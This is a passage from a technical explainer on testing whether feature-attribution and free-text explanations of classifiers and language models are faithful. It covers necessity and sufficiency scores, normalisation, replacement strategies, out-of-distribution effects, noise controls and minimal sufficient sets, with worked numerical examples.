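Some of their examples are extreme versions of the two worked cases. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and a person had marked only one of them as the rationale. The marked attack scored 1.0 for sufficiency and 0.001 for comprehensiveness. In another example, the model had to compare a man who "sits" on a couch with a man who is "laying" down on it. Those two words scored 0.999 for comprehensiveness and 0.002 for sufficiency.

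Carton and colleagues call the couch result a failure of the metric, because the two words should be enough to show that the sentences conflict. They are enough for a person, but the model may have needed the other words, in which case the low score is correct. The model may also have failed on such an odd two-word input, a problem that affects every test that deletes text.

A third example is harder to defend. The comment "makes sense . have a good one ." contains no attack, so the annotator marked no words. The empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency because the model predicts "no attack" even when the input is blank.

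Carton and colleagues correct for this by also running the model on an empty text. They call the difference between its confidence on the full text and on the empty text the **null difference**, and they measure both scores against it:

- Normalised comprehensiveness = (drop without the rationale) / (null difference)
- Normalised sufficiency = 1 − (drop on the rationale alone) / (null difference)

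They then limit both results to between 0 and 1. The correction can reverse a verdict. Suppose the model's confidence on an empty text is 0.50 in the first worked case. The null difference is 0.45, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.02/0.45, or 0.96. The rationale is still enough but not needed. If the confidence on an empty text is 0.90 instead, the null difference is only 0.05. Normalised comprehensiveness rises to 1 and normalised sufficiency falls to 0.60. Removing the rationale now takes away everything the text had contributed to the model's confidence. When the null difference is this small, a shift of 0.01 or 0.02 in the model's confidence on any run would change the scores a great deal. A tester should therefore report the null difference alongside the scores.

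A change in confidence can also be a poor predictor of a change in accuracy. Human rationales had almost the same sufficiency on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, as on SST, a set of snippets from film reviews. Yet when RoBERTa was given only the rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST.

Carton and colleagues also dropped a growing share of the rationales' words at random and recalculated both scores. If the words are redundant, sufficiency should fall slowly, because the remaining words still support the answer. Comprehensiveness should fall quickly, because each dropped word goes back into the rest of the text and can support the answer there. If the words work only in combination, sufficiency should fall quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. The words in the human rationales looked redundant for film reviews and personal attacks, but dependent on one another for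 MultiRC and e-SNLI.

### Are the top features of LIME and SHAP necessary or sufficient?

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) asked a similar question about models that use tables of personal data, such as a loan applicant's income and credit history. They tested LIME and SHAP. SHAP estimates Shapley values by averaging how much each feature adds to the prediction across different combinations of the other features.

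Their method uses counterfactuals, which are edited inputs that get a different prediction. To test whether a feature is necessary, they let a search program change only that feature and count how many of the requested counterfactuals it finds. To test sufficiency, they freeze the feature and let the program change everything else. The sufficiency score is the success rate with nothing frozen minus the success rate with the feature frozen. If the program succeeds every time with nothing frozen and 95% of the time with income frozen, income's sufficiency score is 5%.

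They tested this on 200 cases from each of three datasets. In German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. The features outside the top three had a necessity of almost 100% when changed together. Sufficiency was close to zero in both German-Credit and Adult-Income.

The exception was LendingClub, where the lender had summarised each applicant's prospects in a loan grade. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but the top feature's sufficiency stayed below 20% when the program searched for varied counterfactuals.

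These tests are demanding, which explains some of the low scores. The German-Credit test compares one feature against 17. A feature with only two possible values also cannot supply eight different counterfactuals, so necessity tends to fall as the number requested rises. The sufficiency test is stricter than ERASER's because the program searches for a combination of other features that will overturn the prediction, and few single facts about a borrower could prevent that.

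Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings were informative. But calling the top feature "important" can mislead. If a bank told a rejected applicant to change that feature, the advice would often be useless, and if the bank used that feature alone to predict other rejections, it would often be wrong.

### Two scores for each word

Balkır and colleagues measure necessity and sufficiency separately for each word instead of giving it a single importance score. To test the necessity of "women" in "I hate women", they replace it, sometimes along with other words, to produce sentences such as "I hate surprises", and count how often the classifier stops flagging the sentence. To test its sufficiency, they keep "women", replace other words, and count how often the classifier still flags the sentence. They get about 100 results per word on average,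 using a language model to generate the replacements. They trained this model on harmless text so that it would not add new abuse, which could cause the classifier to flag the sentence for the wrong reason.

The two scores can expose a bias that is hard to see from the flags alone. One classifier correctly flagged both "These women disgust me so much" and the same sentence about Muslims. In the first sentence, "women" had a necessity of 0.99 and a sufficiency of 0.30, and "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96, so the flag depended on both the group and the expression of contempt. In the second, "Muslims" scored 1 on both measures and "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.20, so the flag depended almost entirely on the name of the group.

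Balkır and colleagues linked the two scores to different false alarms by testing six classifiers. On each of three datasets, known as Founta, Davidson and Vidgen after their first authors, they trained one classifier to detect hate speech and another to detect abuse in general. They measured the two scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. Then they counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive statements about the groups targeted in those sentences, such as "I love" followed by the group's name.

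| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless statements about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless statements about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

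The sufficiency scores closely track the false-alarm rates. Every score below 0.40 goes with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and every score above 0.70 goes with a rate of at least 36%. By contrast, the average SHAP scores for "Muslims" were nearly the same in the two abuse classifiers trained on Founta and Davidson (0.39 and 0.37), even though one flagged 78% of harmless statements about Muslims and the other 22%.

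Low necessity is associated with the other mistake, flagging abuse that isn't aimed at a protected group. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest average necessity across the two words (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims"), and it flagged 72% of abusive sentences aimed at individuals and 37% of those aimed at objects. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged no sentences of either kind. But it flagged 82% of harmless statements about Muslims because the word was also highly sufficient, a problem that an auditor who measured only necessity would have missed.

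The evidence is weaker for necessity than for sufficiency. Three classifiers with the same necessity for "women", 0.82, flagged 15%, 28% and 61% of the abuse aimed at individuals. Some of these flags also aren't really mistakes, since a classifier trained to detect abuse in general should flag a threat against one person. Flagging 37% of complaints about objects is harder to justify.

### Applying the scores to current language models

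A chatbot usually writes text instead of choosing a label, so researchers have had to adapt the two scores. One option is to keep the response fixed, edit the prompt, and measure how probable the response remains. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates explanations of fixed responses from six language models, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency among other measures.

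Another option is to let the model write a new response and compare it with the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this with whole sentences of the prompt, which works even when the model's probabilities are hidden. Its scores measure how much of the original response survives, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, whereas in ERASER the reverse is true. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the direction of each. When the researchers removed the cited sentences from prompts about people's biographies, models could still write plausible text from memory, a problem that small classifiers rarely have.

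*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) tested how removing some of a model's attention layers to make it cheaper to run affects explanations of its answers. It applied the ERASER scores to LIME and SHAP explanations of five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. On a set of yes/no questions, removing one layer from Llama-3 8B left its accuracy at 82%, but the comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and their sufficiency score worsened from 0.127 to 0.349. With four layers removed, both scores were close to their original values.

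Tropeano and colleagues point out that both scores depend on the model's confidence. A less confident model has less confidence to lose, so both drops tend to be smaller, which makes the same rationale look less necessary and more sufficient. The changes in the scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the explanations became unfaithful and then recovered.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give a more general reason not to compare these scores across models, which is that the best achievable score differs between models. They show this with two toy models with four yes/no features. The OR model outputs 0.7 if either of the first two features is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is. The AND model adds the same amounts only when both features in a pair are present. Both models output 1 when all four features are present. The researchers then remove the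 features one at a time and average the drops from 1. No ranking of the features can score above 0.60 for comprehensiveness on the OR model, because the first removal never changes the output. The best ranking on the AND model scores 0.925. For sufficiency, where lower is better, the best score is 0.325 on the OR model and 0.65 on the AND model.

Real models differ in this way too. Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another on the same short reviews. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Their solution is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could achieve, and to report where the actual score falls between them:

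Normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Checking every ordering is practical only for very short texts, since even ten words have more than 3.6 million orderings, so they also provide a faster approximate search. Across 12 classifiers, normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. A tester choosing between LIME and SHAP for a single model can therefore usually skip this step, though it is needed for comparing two models. Tropeano and colleagues did not normalise their scores. Removing a layer creates a different model, so shifted limits could explain some of the changes they saw.

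Other researchers have tried to avoid a cut-off between words that belong to the rationale and words that don't by using "soft" versions of the two scores. These keep or blank out each word at random, with a probability equal to its importance score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, which makes its evidence appear better. On film reviews with a Llama model, random importance scores kept about 80 words on average, while several established methods kept about 20. The random scores then reached 0.132 on soft sufficiency, and none of those methods scored above 0.089.

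Huang and Chan fix this by raising each method's importance scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. They then repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. After this correction, their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both a Llama and a Mistral model, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency. Most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when at least half of the text remained, which is discouraging for explaining an answer with a few words.

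Better measurement will not always make the two scores agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, using a model with four features and an exact score for each input. After rescaling, the model's score on the full input is 1:

| Rationale | Score on the rationale alone | Score without the rationale | ERASER sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness |
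|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 are the better rationale by sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 are better by comprehensiveness. The two tests disagree even though there is no measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to the rationale itself because, like most explanations, it leaves unclear which causal claim is meant.

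## Choosing what replaces the removed text

Even when an explanation's claim is clear, a tester has to decide what to put in place of the text they take away, and this choice can reverse the result. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" positive, and the explanation cites "superb". There are at least five ways to test whether that word was necessary:

| Replacement | End of the edited review | Question it answers |
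|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the acting is" | Does the label survive without the word? |
| Mask | "the acting is (unknown)" | Does the label survive when the word is visibly missing? |
| Opposite value | "the acting is awful" | Does the label survive when the evidence points the other way? |
| Similar value | "the acting is excellent" | Does the label depend on this exact word? |
| Text from a language model | "the acting is uneven", "the acting is solid" and so on | How often does the label survive across plausible alternatives? |

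The classifier will probably keep the positive label if "excellent" replaces "superb" and drop it if "awful" does. "Superb" would then fail the necessity test with the first replacement and pass it with the second. In a sufficiency test, the tester keeps "superb" and has to choose what replaces everything else.

### What each replacement is good for

Deletion is easy because it requires no new wording. It works well on passages that stand alone, such as one paragraph of an email, because the rest still reads naturally. Deleting single words often breaks sentences and can create new meanings, as when "never dull" becomes "dull". Deletion may also be impossible with a form, if the lender's model requires a value in the income box.

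A mask shows that something has been removed. BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, was initially trained to fill in masked words, so masks at least appeared in its training. A chatbot processes "unknown" as ordinary text, and a missing fact can be informative in itself. A lender's model might reject anyone whose income is unknown, so Pawar and colleagues preferred valid values to "unknown" in their main necessity test on client profiles. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that strange edits can also make a language model refuse to answer, which leads a tester to overstate necessity if refusals are counted as changed outputs.

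An opposite value keeps the input complete and is the replacement most likely to reveal an influence. But it adds new evidence as well as removing the old. Replacing praise with "awful", for example, adds criticism. If the lender's model approves an applicant after her income rises from $20,000 to $200,000, the model clearly uses income, but a rise that large might outweigh almost any other problem. Opposite values can also produce unlikely combinations, such as a 19-year-old student with a $200,000 salary.

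Replacing the removed text with a similar value is a weak test of necessity, because the stated reason is still present, but it is more useful as a control. If the model refused an applicant because of a low income, it should still refuse when the income rises from $20,000 to $21,000, but not when it rises much further.

A language model can write many fluent replacements, which lets the tester report how often the output changes. But it might put the reason back ("the acting is wonderful") or add a new one. Balkır and colleagues reduced this risk by training their generator on harmless text. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that synthetic text can contain hidden patterns that affect the output, partly because models tend to favour text written by models. Madsen and colleagues have the tested model write the edit itself. In one example, they ask it to change a résumé so that the model's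 hiring recommendation would flip, then submit the new résumé in a separate session. This checks whether the model can predict its own behaviour, but the edit may change several things at once.

### When the edited input is too strange

An input is **out of distribution** if it is unlike the data the model learned from. If an edited input is out of distribution, the output may change because the input is strange, not because the removed part mattered.

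Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies from scratch on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed, so lost information can explain only a small part of the original model's drop in accuracy.

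**Remove and retrain** (ROAR) tests an explanation method by using it to rank the pixels in every training and test image by importance. The procedure replaces the top-ranked pixels, trains new models on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random one does. Many popular explanation methods did no better than random.

An artificial dataset shows why retraining helps. Only four of its 16 features were informative, and Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first, following the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

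Retraining is a problem for testing faithfulness because the new model is not the one that gave the explanation. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "a joy", and a classifier relies only on "superb". A new model trained without "superb" may learn to use "a joy", so its accuracy would stay high even though the explanation was right about the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they remove increasing shares of the pixels to look for a sudden drop. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent "blurriness bias" in the resulting scores. ROAR is therefore better for comparing explanation methods across a whole dataset than for checking one explanation, and testers can't use it on a model they can only query.

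Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question part of this reasoning. They argue that when one particular model's confidence drops, the cause is clear, because the tester replaced some words. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

Hase and colleagues also object to strange inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, a model's behaviour depends heavily on accidents of training, such as its random initial parameters. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a bare mask, which never appeared in that training. Every importance score would depend on how the model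 responds to the bare mask, so two trained copies of the model could agree on every real word and still get different scores.

### Making edited inputs less strange

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from film-review snippets and sentence pairs. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models from ten random starting points each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement.

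The best results came from replacing each word with a mask symbol or blocking the model's attention to it. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best method for RoBERTa on film reviews. Replacing each word's internal representation with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on the same dataset. Averaging over words supplied by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

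That last result is surprising, since fluent text should look more normal than a row of masks. It is a reason to check generated replacements, but it doesn't show that they are the strangest inputs, because accuracy is only a proxy for strangeness. A fluent replacement can also be misleading, as when the generator fills a gap in a positive review with "dreadful".

Hase and colleagues' main solution is **counterfactual training**, which makes edited inputs familiar to the model. For each example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but most of its words removed at random. This improved accuracy on edited inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between replacement methods, though it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points. Unlike ROAR, it lets a tester check individual explanations of the model that people will use. But the developer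 has to adopt it before deployment, so it doesn't help an outside auditor. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* also changes training, so that a network learns to supply its own small set of sufficient features.

The "soft" versions of the ERASER scores are another attempt to avoid strange inputs. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) explains that they can zero some, rather than all, of the numbers that represent a word. But partly erased words also rarely appear in training.

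### Why sufficiency tests usually suffer more

Sufficiency tests usually remove more of the input than necessity tests do. Hase and colleagues kept between 5% and 50% of the words when measuring sufficiency, and removed between 5% and 50% when measuring comprehensiveness, which tests necessity. If an explanation cites 5 words of a 100-word review, the necessity test leaves 95 words of nearly normal text, while the sufficiency test leaves only the 5 cited words, without their context.

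Strange input often lowers a model's confidence in its original label, which makes the cited words look more necessary and less sufficient than they are. The errors reverse if the model tends to give that label to any strange input. For example, Carton and colleagues' classifier predicted "no attack" for a blank comment.

The amount of text removed is only a rough guide. Hase and colleagues scored the best explanations found by random search, on models with and without counterfactual training. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, counterfactual training worsened the sufficiency score by about 17 points and comprehensiveness by only 3. On four datasets with longer documents, comprehensiveness fell by 13 to 24 points, while sufficiency changed by less than 5.

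One possible reason is that the researchers never removed the question or claim that came with each of those documents, so the sufficiency test kept more of the normal input. Another is that training on fragments may teach a model to use backup evidence, which would actually make any one phrase less necessary. The lower comprehensiveness would then reflect a change in the model as well as a correction to the score.

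A tester who cannot retrain the model can still run a control by removing the same number of uncited words at random. If removing 5 random words changes the output as often as removing the 5 cited words, the necessity test provides little evidence about the cited words. For the sufficiency test, the tester can keep only 5 random words as a control.

### Why sufficiency depends on the reference distribution

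A fluent, familiar replacement still has to come from somewhere. A **reference distribution** is the set of alternative inputs, with their probabilities, that supplies the replacements. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) builds it into the definitions of both properties. For a chosen tolerance ε:

- A set of features is sufficient if keeping it, and drawing everything else from the reference distribution, gives an average output within ε of the original.
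- A set is necessary if replacing it, and keeping everything else, gives an average output within ε of the model's average when the whole input comes from the reference distribution.

This version of necessity is stricter than requiring only that the output change, because removing the set must return the model fully to its baseline. Carton and colleagues similarly compared each drop in confidence with the drop for an empty text.

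These definitions apply to highlighted words or other input features, which a tester can keep in place while changing the rest. A free-text explanation is harder to test because it may not match any particular words in the input. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency to free text by holding the explanation fixed instead of the input features. The tester runs the model on other inputs that could have received the same explanation, and the explanation is sufficient if the model's outputs on those inputs match its original output.

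If a model's output varies across the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can provably be sufficient under one reference distribution and insufficient under another.

Suppose a model checks expense claims. It rejects any claim over $50 that has no receipt and accepts all others. It rejects an $80 taxi fare and explains, "Rejected because there was no receipt." A tester collects 20 other claims without receipts from each of two departments, and counts the explanation as sufficient if the model rejects at least 90% of them:

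| Source of the claims | Over $50 | $50 or less | Rejected | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | 19 | 1 | 95% | Yes |
| Office staff | 4 | 16 | 20% | No |

The model and the explanation are the same in both rows. The results differ because the explanation leaves out the $50 limit, which matters much more for office staff. If the explanation were "Rejected because it was over $50 and had no receipt", the model would reject every claim that fits it, so the explanation would be sufficient under any distribution of such claims.

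A tester should therefore choose the distribution to suit the explanation's use. If office staff will use the explanation to predict which claims the model will reject, the second row is the relevant one.

### Letting the model supply the alternatives

Nguyen and colleagues' own test takes the reference distribution from the model. They call the property **self-consistent sufficiency**, and their score for it SCSuff. Nguyen and colleagues measure it in five steps:

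1. Give the model an input and record its output.
2. Ask the model to explain that output.
3. Give the model the explanation and ask it to write other inputs that would fit.
4. Run the original task on those inputs.
5. Compare the distribution of the new outputs with that of the original output.

In the expenses example, the model would receive the explanation "Rejected because there was no receipt" and invent other claims without receipts. If it then accepted many of them because they were small, the explanation would score poorly.

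The test doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what the explanation left out. Many earlier tests plant an influence, such as a hint that the answer is (A), and check whether the explanation mentions it, so they can detect only the omissions that researchers thought to look for. SCSuff agreed with such tests where both applied.

The language models' explanations were generally insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the test favours the models, because each model writes the alternatives using its own assumptions about which inputs fit. If a model's explanation omits the $50 limit but the model still applies it when writing alternatives, it may generate only large claims, and the explanation will pass. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that the explanation leaves something out.

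A pass is weaker evidence because the invented inputs may not resemble those the model will receive in use. An explanation might also pass by stating the output. For example, the explanation "This message is abusive" could lead a model to write abusive messages and then flag them all, without revealing what counted as abuse in the original message.

SCSuff scores were only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how uncertain its outputs were. *Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier abstract of the same work, called the scores uncorrelated with these properties. Either way, users can't assume that a bigger or more accurate model gives more complete explanations. But Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's internal activity at the last word could predict which explanations would get the highest and lowest scores. That might eventually help developers catch insufficient explanations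 without generating new inputs each time.

### Checking for noise

A language model's random sampling can change some outputs even when the input stays the same. Whichever replacement a tester chooses, they should therefore also run the unedited input many times and record how often the output changes.

The first step is to choose the output to compare against. The most common output across the unedited runs is usually the best choice. If the model gives the original output only 15% of the time, about 85% of reruns would differ from it even without an edit.

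Suppose a model usually rates a prompt "high risk". The tester runs the unedited prompt 100 times, then runs it 100 times without the cited passage and 100 times with only the cited passage:

| Version of the prompt | "High risk" | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85 | 15 |
| Cited passage removed | 55 | 45 |
| Only the cited passage kept | 68 | 32 |

The raw necessity score is 45%, but 15% of the ratings change without any edit, so removing the cited passage accounts for 30 percentage points. The realistic maximum for sufficiency is 85%, because rerunning the full prompt gives the same rating only 85% of the time. Keeping only the cited passage scores 68%, which is 17 points below that maximum.

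The number of runs also matters. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 12 points either way. With 10 runs of each, it would be about 38 points, so the tester could not rule out that the passage had no effect.

*From Plausible to Actionable* notes that changes in spacing, capital letters or punctuation can alter a language model's output, and recommends treating this sensitivity as a separate source of variation. A tester can measure it by making small edits that should not matter, such as removing a comma, but not by rerunning the same text. If such edits change 25 of 100 ratings, the raw necessity score of 45 points is only 20 points higher than a trivial edit would produce.

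It is better to report these rates alongside any subtracted score. Increases from 1% to 6% and from 46% to 51% are both 5 points, but in the second case the model's output was close to a coin toss before anyone edited the prompt.

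## Finding redundant and joint causes

When the two tests disagree and noise doesn't explain it, the stated factor usually either has a backup that can produce the same output or works only in combination with another factor. In the OR filter, either the threat or the slur is enough, so each is sufficient but not necessary. The insult and the identity term in the AND filter work only together, so each is necessary but not sufficient. A factor that fails both tests may be irrelevant, or it may both have a backup and need another factor. To find out which, a tester has to remove and keep factors in groups.

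### Overdetermination and preemption

One way a cause can have a backup is **overdetermination**, in which two or more causes are present and each is enough for the outcome, so removing only one doesn't change the outcome. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a classic example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same time and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it.

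In **preemption**, one cause produces the outcome, but a backup would have produced it if the first cause had not. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

A necessity test on Suzy's throw gives the same result in both stories, because the bottle would still break without it. But Billy helped break the bottle only in the first story.

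Editing a model's input can't show whether an output had two redundant causes or only one. Suppose a filter flags any message that contains a threat or a slur. One version always checks for both, while another checks for threats first and looks for slurs only if it finds no threat. When a message contains both, the threat and the slur are each enough to make the first version flag it, but the second version flags it because of the threat alone. The two versions give the same output for every possible message, so a tester would have to look inside the filter to know whether "flagged because of the threat" is a complete explanation.

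### A factor that fails both tests

Consider a stricter filter that flags a message only if it contains a threat or a slur and also names another user. If A is the threat, B the slur and C the name, the rule is "(A or B) and C". Someone sends a message with all three, and the filter flags it. These are the results of keeping every possible combination:

| Kept | Removed | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
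| A, B, C | Nothing | Yes |
| B, C | A | Yes |
| A, C | B | Yes |
| A, B | C | No |
| A | B, C | No |
| B | A, C | No |
| C | A, B | No |
| Nothing | A, B, C | No |

The message is still flagged if only the threat is removed, and it isn't flagged if only the threat is kept. The threat therefore fails both the necessity and sufficiency tests, as low income did with the lender's model. The slur also fails both. Only the name passes the necessity test, so a tester who stopped here might report that the filter flagged the message for naming someone and that the abuse had no effect.

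The full table corrects this mistake. A **minimal sufficient set**, like a complete causal pie, is enough for the output, but not if any member is dropped. There are two here, {A, C} and {B, C}, and two minimal sets whose removal flips the output, {C} and {A, B}. The threat belongs to one set of each kind, while an irrelevant factor, such as a greeting, would belong to none.

### How the two kinds of set are related

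Removing a set of factors produces the same edited message as keeping only the others. A set is therefore necessary exactly when its complement (the factors outside it) is not sufficient. For example, removing {A, B} stops the flag because {C} is not sufficient, but removing {A} doesn't because {B, C} is.

The two lists of minimal sets also determine each other. To flip the output, a tester has to remove at least one member of every sufficient set. A **hitting set** of a list shares at least one member with every set on the list, and it is minimal if dropping any member stops it from being a hitting set. The minimal hitting sets of {A, C} and {B, C} are {C} and {A, B}, and the minimal hitting sets of those are {A, C} and {B, C} again.

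*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that this holds in general. The paper calls a minimal sufficient set an answer to "Why?" and a minimal flipping set an answer to "Why not?", as in "Why didn't I get the loan?"

The relationship helps check whether a list is complete. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a small decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. By its rules, the person reads any short text that starts a new thread or has a known author, which is "(A or B) and C" again. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new" as the only minimal sufficient set. If it were the only one, changing the thread from new to follow-up would flip the prediction. It doesn't, because "short and by a known author" is also sufficient. The omission suggests that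 redundant causes are easy to overlook, even in a tree with four features.

Ignatiev and colleagues also point out that a feature can flip a prediction alone exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. An ordinary necessity test therefore finds only factors like the name, and misses any factor that is absent from at least one of those sets. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set. A tester can therefore check whether a factor matters at all by searching for whichever kind of set is easier to find.

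These results depend on strict definitions. A set of features is sufficient only if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take, and a set can flip the output if some change to its members' values would flip it. Under these definitions, adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient. This isn't guaranteed if sufficiency is tested by simply deleting the other features. In the review "never dull and a joy", the words "a joy" may be enough for a positive label, while "dull" and "a joy" without "never" may not be.

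The link can also break when a tester uses rates. If "sufficient" means that the output stays the same in at least 90% of runs, then a matching definition of "necessary" would require the output to change in more than 10%. Most testers would want a higher bar for necessity, and then a set can fail the necessity test even though its complement isn't sufficient.

### What it costs to search for sets

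The number of possible sets doubles with each added factor, so 10 factors have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion. Hitting sets offer a shortcut, but finding the smallest one is also hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) classifies this problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, but notes that modern solvers handle it in practice.

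Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal set of both kinds for models built from many small decision trees, on six public datasets. Decisions about loan applicants in the German dataset had an average of 59 minimal sufficient sets and 67 minimal flipping sets, and listing them took about 17 seconds per decision. Decisions in the Lending dataset had about two of each kind, and listing them took 0.1 seconds. The large number of sets in the German dataset could help explain why the top features had such low necessity in Mothilal and Tan's tests on German credit data, although those tests used different models.

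The lists can show whether a feature flips the prediction alone or only together with others, which importance scores don't show. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, then compared its flipping sets with SHAP's weights. SHAP gave high weights to pixels both at the edges and in the middle of the images. Many of the edge pixels could flip the prediction alone. The generated images often had a few grey pixels there, and the model had learned to use them. The pixels in the middle flipped the prediction only in pairs, so a tester who changed one pixel at a time would have missed them.

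Listing every set this way requires a complete logical description of the model, which nobody outside the developer has for a commercial chatbot. But anyone who can query a model can find one minimal sufficient set with relatively few queries. The tester removes the factors one at a time and puts a factor back only if removing it changes the output. With the filter, removing A leaves the flag in place, so A stays out. Removing B as well stops the flag, so the tester puts B back, and the same happens with C. The result is {B, C}, while starting with B instead gives {A, C}.

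The reverse procedure finds a flipping set. The tester starts with every factor removed, restores them one at a time, and removes a factor again if restoring it brings back the flag. If the tester restores A, then B, then C, the flag returns only at C, so the flipping set is {C}. If the tester restores C first, A and B each bring back the flag, so the flipping set is {A, B}.

Each pass needs only one run per factor, or 20 runs for 20 factors, plus repeats to allow for noise. But a pass finds only one set, and which one depends on the order in which the factors are tested. Trying several orders will often reveal more sets but may still miss some.

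### Tests that allow for backups

The most direct way to handle redundancy is to remove the suspected backups together. Removing both the threat and the slur stops the flag, which shows that the abuse mattered. But removing a greeting along with them would also stop the flag, so the tester has to restore the pieces one at a time to see which removals were needed. Larger removals also make the input stranger, so it becomes more important to run a control that removes the same amount of other text.

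The tester can also disable the backup first and then run the necessity test. If the tester deletes the slur, the flag depends on the threat. This takes little work when the tester has a good idea of what the backup is. But it can credit a factor that did nothing in the original case, because it shows what that factor would do without the other factor. If someone stops Suzy from throwing, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy, even in the story where his rock hit nothing.

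Lawyers face the same problem when two people independently cause one harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test counts a factor as a cause if it is a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions that were present. The threat passes the test because {A, C} is sufficient, but C alone is not. The test resembles Mackie's INUS condition.

Preemption is also a problem for the NESS test. Billy's throw guaranteed that the bottle would break, so a purely logical version of the test would count it as a cause even when Suzy's rock hit the bottle first. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) therefore replaces logical sufficiency with causal sufficiency, and prefers a version in which the sufficient set must produce the outcome along a particular causal route. Billy's throw had no such route because his rock never hit the bottle.

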